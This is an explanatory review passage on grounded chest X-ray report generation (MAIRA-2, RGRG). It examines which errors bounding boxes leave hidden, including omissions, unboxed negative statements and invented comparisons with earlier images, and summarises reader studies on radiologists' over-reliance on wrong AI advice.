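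A weaker remedy is to train an ordinary network to keep its heatmap inside the lungs. In *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) add a penalty whenever the heatmap has more weight outside the lungs than inside. With this and a second penalty, the F1 score of DenseNet-121 rose from 0.899 to 0.931. They concede that a better-placed heatmap doesn't ensure the network relies on the right evidence. DenseNet-121's receptive field covers their entire image, so the network could avoid the penalty and still use a marker outside the lungs, by carrying information from the marker to positions over the lungs.

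Restricting a prediction to one region can reduce performance much more than dividing the whole image into squares does. Wu and colleagues compared predicting nine findings in Chest ImaGenome from the features of an anatomical region, from the whole image, and from the region features together with the correlations between findings.

| Method | Mean AUC, nine findings | AUC, pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
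| Region features | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Whole image | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Region features and correlations between findings | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Using the correlations between findings recovered the whole average loss, but it let the prediction for one finding depend on evidence for others, so a box around one region no longer accounts for the result. The correlations didn't help for pneumothorax, where the whole image still scored 0.16 higher than the region features. The extra information may have been legitimate context or a chest tube outside the region. The methods also used different networks, so the region restriction may not explain the entire gap.

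## What errors do boxes leave hidden, and do they help readers?

Readers can catch some mistakes, such as a fracture reported in an intact bone, by comparing a sentence with its box. They miss others, even if every box is well placed and the network relied on the boxed area.

### Missed findings

A finding the system misses gets no sentence and no box, so nothing prompts the radiologist to look there. Bannur and colleagues had a thoracic radiologist correct 20 randomly chosen MAIRA-2 reports on X-rays from GR-Bench. The radiologist could accept, edit or delete each sentence and add new ones, and rated how much each mistake would matter for the patient's treatment.

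The radiologist accepted 123 of the 135 sentences (91%) as written. Six reports needed no correction and another eight needed only one. The 25 corrections consisted of 11 edits, two deletions and 12 added sentences. (The edits and deletions come to 13, which would leave 122 accepted sentences.)

| Type of mistake | Corrections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 15 | Two fractured ribs on the right |
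| Wrong classification | 3 | "The heart size is normal" for a mildly enlarged heart |
| Too specific | 2 | "Cholecystectomy" (gallbladder removal) where the image shows only some earlier abdominal surgery |
| Wrong location | 2 | An infiltrate in the left lower lobe instead of the lingula, part of the left upper lobe |
| Imprecise wording | 2 | "The lungs show no effusion" instead of "No pleural effusion" |
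| Wrong change over time | 1 | "Bilateral infiltrates have improved", with no earlier X-ray to compare |

Only two mistakes could have seriously affected treatment, and both were omissions. One was an infiltrate in the lingula that needed treatment, for example with antibiotics. The other was the pair of rib fractures, in a patient whose X-ray request mentioned chest pain. The radiologist's only correction to that report was to add the fractures, so checking each sentence against its box would have found nothing wrong. Other omissions were trivial, such as nipple shadows or a missing "No pleural effusion".

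One radiologist considered the reports acceptable as drafts, comparable to the work of a junior to mid-level trainee, but read only 20 fairly simple cases, five of them normal. The radiologist reviewed only the text, although the software could display the boxes, so the test provides no evidence about whether the boxes made checking easier.

In a large study described in the systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, readers noted missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI-drafted chest X-ray reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. The rates are similar, but a radiologist who works from a draft has to notice what the draft leaves out.

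### The wrong disease in the right place

Several diseases can produce the same white patch on an X-ray, so a box around the patch is correct whichever disease the sentence names. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which software wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage, or bleeding into the air sacs of the lung. Radiologists rated the accompanying explanations as largely correct, but they misled doctors into agreeing with the wrong diagnosis.

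In one of the milder cases in the MAIRA-2 review, surgical clips in the abdomen led the model to report a gallbladder removal, though other operations also leave clips. In another, it reported a small left effusion where the radiologist would also have allowed for thickening of the pleura, which can look much the same. Even a perfect box around the clips or the edge of the lung would not show which operation the patient had, or whether the finding was fluid or thickening.

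Overlapping anatomy causes a similar problem with locations. On a frontal X-ray, the lingula lies partly in front of the left lower lobe, so the same box can fit an infiltrate in either. MAIRA-2 reported an infiltrate in the lower lobe that the radiologist saw in the lingula. Its box could have been right on the flat image even though the sentence named the wrong lobe.

### Negative statements and diffuse findings

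MAIRA-2 draws no box for a negative statement, so a false one looks the same as a true one. In one plain report, it wrote "There is no focal consolidation", but the radiologist's report implied a consolidation in the right lower lobe. Two of the 20 reviewed reports stated that the bones were intact, then described degenerative changes of the spine or demineralised bones. The radiologist deleted both false sentences. Bannur and colleagues acknowledge that RadFact does not detect such contradictions because it evaluates each sentence separately.

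RGRG shows a region beside its negative sentences. But a box around the whole left lung beside "There is no pneumothorax" shows the radiologist only which lung to search, and the search takes as long as it would have without the sentence.

Diffuse findings also have no useful region to box. In one GR-Bench example, MAIRA-2 failed to report that the lungs were hyperlucent (darker than normal), which can indicate trapped air. The change affects the lungs as a whole, so MAIRA-2 might not have boxed it even if it had reported it. A reader who has learned to expect a box for every abnormality cannot tell whether a diffuse finding is absent or was omitted.

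Even when a diffuse or two-sided finding has a box, much of the evidence can lie outside it. Lotfinia and colleagues asked two radiologists whether 120 marked boxes covered the main location of the finding. One said yes for 58 boxes and the other for 47. Both also answered questions about X-rays with the boxed area blacked out, and the share of correct answers that depended on the box was almost three times as high for one radiologist as for the other. The amount of evidence inside a box therefore depends partly on who is reading the image.

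### Boxes too large to check a small finding

A radiologist reviewing another MAIRA-2 report agreed that the X-ray showed an effusion, a little fluid in the minor fissure (the narrow gap between the upper and middle lobes of the right lung), and a consolidation or collapse lower down. But two of the boxes were too big, including the one for the fluid in the fissure. A large box around a thin line of fluid contains mostly normal lung, so the reader still has to find the line.

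RGRG's boxes hide missed findings because they are designed to surround whole anatomical regions. The box for an upper lung zone looks the same whether or not the zone contains a nodule. If RGRG misses the nodule, as it nearly always does, and writes that the zone is clear, the box doesn't reveal the mistake.

A box would help most with small findings. Bannur and colleagues cite interviews with radiologists and other clinicians which found that radiologists can usually locate a finding from words such as "left lung consolidation". A box that covers the whole region adds little to words that already name it. Radiologists have more trouble with small or overlapping findings, such as a small pneumothorax or a mass behind the heart.

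### Comparisons with X-rays that the model never saw

Radiologists usually compare a new X-ray with earlier ones, and their reports often contain words such as "unchanged" and "improved". A model trained on these reports learns to write such words whether or not it receives an earlier image. RGRG receives only one X-ray, but Tanida and colleagues noticed that its descriptions of abnormal regions tended to refer to earlier examinations.

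In one RGRG example, the generated report described "a decrease in the extent of the right pleural effusion", but the radiologist reported a slight increase. Two sentences later, the generated report described the same effusion as unchanged, which contradicted its earlier statement and was also wrong.

A second example shows the same failure less obviously. RGRG described an effusion on the right and collapsed tissue at the base of both lungs as "unchanged". According to the radiologist, the effusion had grown and the changes at the lung bases were new. An "unchanged" effusion probably gets less attention than a growing one, so the mistake could delay treatment.

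RGRG's box for the right lung can't show whether "decreased", "unchanged" or "increased" is correct, because a single image doesn't show the direction of change. A reader has to open the earlier X-ray to check the word, even though the sentence reads as if that comparison has already been made.

MAIRA-2 can take as inputs the earlier X-ray, its report, and the Comparison section, where the radiologist notes which earlier images were available. Bannur and colleagues tested how much these inputs matter by removing them during training, during use, or both. They used 2,181 MIMIC-CXR test cases with an earlier X-ray, and a language model detected which generated reports mentioned a comparison. The language model was right in 96% to 98% of cases in a separate check.

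| Inputs in training | Inputs in use | Reports that mention a comparison | Logical precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier exam and Comparison section | Both | 85.6% | 52.6% |
| Earlier exam and Comparison section | Comparison section only | 72.9% | 51.5% |
| Earlier exam and Comparison section | Earlier exam only | 71.2% | 47.9% |
| Earlier exam and Comparison section | Neither | 38.6% | 45.5% |
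| Neither | Neither | 75.8% | 50.6% |

The model that never received these inputs mentioned comparisons in 75.8% of its reports, close to the dataset's background rate of 75%. A model trained with the inputs but tested without them did so in 38.6% of its reports, about half as often. Both models invented these comparisons, since they had nothing to compare the image with.

In the second row, the request mentions an earlier X-ray but the software doesn't receive the image, which could easily happen in a hospital. The model still wrote comparisons in 72.9% of reports. Bannur and colleagues suspect that it uses the Comparison section as a cue for whether to write about change, but needs the earlier image to get the change right. The percentages count only mentions, so they don't show how many of the comparisons in the first row were correct.

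These tests used plain reports, and the benefit may be smaller for grounded ones. Only about 1,000 of MAIRA-2's 72,226 grounded training examples came with an earlier X-ray, though the other reports could still refer to one. Under the annotation protocol, "Left effusion has improved" gets a box on the current image even if the annotator has no earlier image. The model can therefore learn to put a correct box beside a change that nobody checked. The review of 20 reports included such a sentence, "Bilateral infiltrates have improved".

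MAIRA-2's reports also mentioned side views that the model had not been given. On 1,116 test cases, this happened in 36.1% of reports from a version trained without side views and without the section that lists the views taken. The rate was 5.1% for the version trained with both, when it was tested without either.

### Boxes and wrong advice: lung cancer

Tanida and colleagues argue that boxes make sentences easy to verify, but they also warn that as systems become more accurate, doctors may rely on them too much, and that detailed explanations may make this worse. They expect boxes and interactive features to encourage checking. Bannur and colleagues hypothesize more cautiously that boxes help, and cite one experiment in support.

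In that experiment, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*) had six radiologists read the same 90 frontal X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The researchers chose the sham AI's answers and made them wrong on 12 images, calling four cancers normal and eight healthy chests abnormal.

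The first session had no AI. In two others, the radiologists saw the AI's answer, "normal" or "abnormal", without a box. The experimenter told them that this answer would stay in the patient's file in one session and be deleted in the other. In the last session, the answer stayed in the file and every "abnormal" came with a box. The analysis covers five radiologists because it excludes one who guessed that the study was about behaviour. The table gives their estimated error rates on the 12 images with wrong AI advice.

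| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI answer kept on file, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI answer deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI answer kept on file, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong advice led the radiologists to make mistakes that they mostly avoided on their own. When the advice was right, they did better with AI than without it, and they found more cancers with boxes than without. Their confidence in their decisions barely changed.

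The rate of missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% in the session with boxes, but radiologists can't have used a box to check an image that the AI called normal, because those images had none. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other images saved effort, which left more attention for the images without one. Practice could also explain the drop, because the box session always came last, when the radiologists had already read the same images three times.

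False alarms test verification more directly, because the radiologist can look for the cancer inside the box. Boxes lowered the rate of unnecessary CT scans from 86.0% to 80.5%, a difference that could easily be chance, and the rate was still far above the 51.4% without AI. This is the only experiment that Bannur and colleagues cite for verification, and it provides little evidence that radiologists could reject a wrong box.

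The study had only five radiologists, so its missed-cancer figures are based on 20 readings per session and its false-alarm figures on 40. It clearly shows that wrong advice does harm, but its evidence on how much a box reduces that harm is much weaker.

### Where radiologists look when there is a box

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2025) recorded the eye movements of three radiologists reading 180 X-rays from VinDr-CXR. Two thirds of the images had a single nodule or mass. The radiologists read every image with boxes, then again without them at least two weeks later. The researchers had arranged the boxes themselves to give 80% sensitivity and specificity, but told the radiologists that the boxes came from AI with those figures.

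The table gives the number of images each radiologist read correctly, without boxes and then with them, whereas the paper gives percentages. The row for a lesion with a wrong box elsewhere was calculated by subtraction from each radiologist's overall sensitivity.

| Image | Number | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, correct box | 96 | 67 / 80 | 79 / 95 | 61 / 82 |
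| Lesion, no box | 12 | 7 / 8 | 8 / 2 | 5 / 7 |
| Lesion, wrong box elsewhere | 12 | 7 / 9 | 8 / 0 | 6 / 6 |
| Healthy, no box | 48 | 45 / 35 | 31 / 47 | 46 / 42 |
| Healthy, wrong box | 12 | 12 / 11 | 7 / 2 | 12 / 10 |

On the 144 images where the software was right, the three radiologists' readings were correct 76% of the time without boxes and 88% with them. On the 36 images where it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 67% without boxes to 51% with them.

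Radiologist 2 accounts for that entire fall, reading 23 of the 36 images correctly without boxes and only four with them. The other two hardly changed, with a combined 49 of 72 correct without boxes and 51 with them. Radiologist 2 was also by far the fastest, with a median of about 5 seconds per image with correct boxes against 13 to 15 for the others, and looked at about half of the lung area. Fast reading may make over-reliance more likely, but one radiologist's results aren't enough to establish that. If the software misses a lesion, this behaviour is the danger described above, because the radiologist may not look again where there is no box.

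In the session with boxes, radiologists 1 and 3 raised more false alarms on healthy images that had no box. They may have searched these images harder in case the software had missed something.

The eye-tracking analysis covered only images with a correct box. With boxes, the radiologists reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer, and took 4.9 seconds longer overall. Their gaze also covered more of the lungs. Correct boxes seemed to prompt checking, as the developers hope. Some of the extra time may be due to order, since the session with boxes always came first, when the radiologists were new to the images.

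### Sentences, heatmaps and both together

A grounded report shows a sentence and a region together. The closest test of that combination, by Kayser and colleagues, used heatmaps instead of boxes. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students, most of whom were trained to read chest X-rays but did not specialize in it. Each participant read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: a suggested diagnosis alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The suggestion was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was, from 1 to 7.

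Written explanations alone made participants rely too much on the software, and adding a heatmap reduced this overreliance. Text with a heatmap was the most useful of the three kinds of explanation. This is the best evidence so far that attaching a region to a sentence helps, at least for doctors who aren't radiologists.

The benefit depended on the explanation's quality matching that of the diagnosis. An explanation with many errors made participants less accurate when the diagnosis was right, but could help them notice when it was wrong. For example, weak explanations helped participants spot that the software had wrongly suggested atelectasis. A factually correct explanation of a wrong diagnosis made the mistake harder to spot. Better boxes may therefore make it harder for readers to notice when a report names the wrong disease.

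*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* gave doctors eight cases, with or without marks on the image, and non-specialists did better with the marks. Because all the advice was correct, the study can't show whether the same marks would have made wrong advice more convincing.

Studies across medicine disagree on whether explanations improve performance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies of this question. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and worsened in two. Trust rose in four studies, fell in three and did not change in three. In some studies, trust fell because the explanation accompanied wrong advice, which is a desirable response.

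### Does a draft with boxes save time?

Draft reports save time. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* found that the median time to produce a report in routine practice fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds with AI drafts. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a study with a smaller saving, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds per chest X-ray. Radiologists in that study also detected some findings more often with drafts, but one of its authors worked for the company that developed the model.

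Neither result isolates the effect of boxes, and no published reader study appears to have compared grounded reports with the same reports without boxes. The eye-tracking study suggests that boxes by themselves slow radiologists down, so a draft with boxes may save less time than one without them.

The time savings are also largest for normal X-rays, where boxes help least. The median reporting time for these fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. A draft for a normal X-ray consists mostly of negative statements, which MAIRA-2 leaves without boxes. If the software misses a nodule and drafts a normal report, the radiologist may spend 12 seconds on a draft with no box to check.
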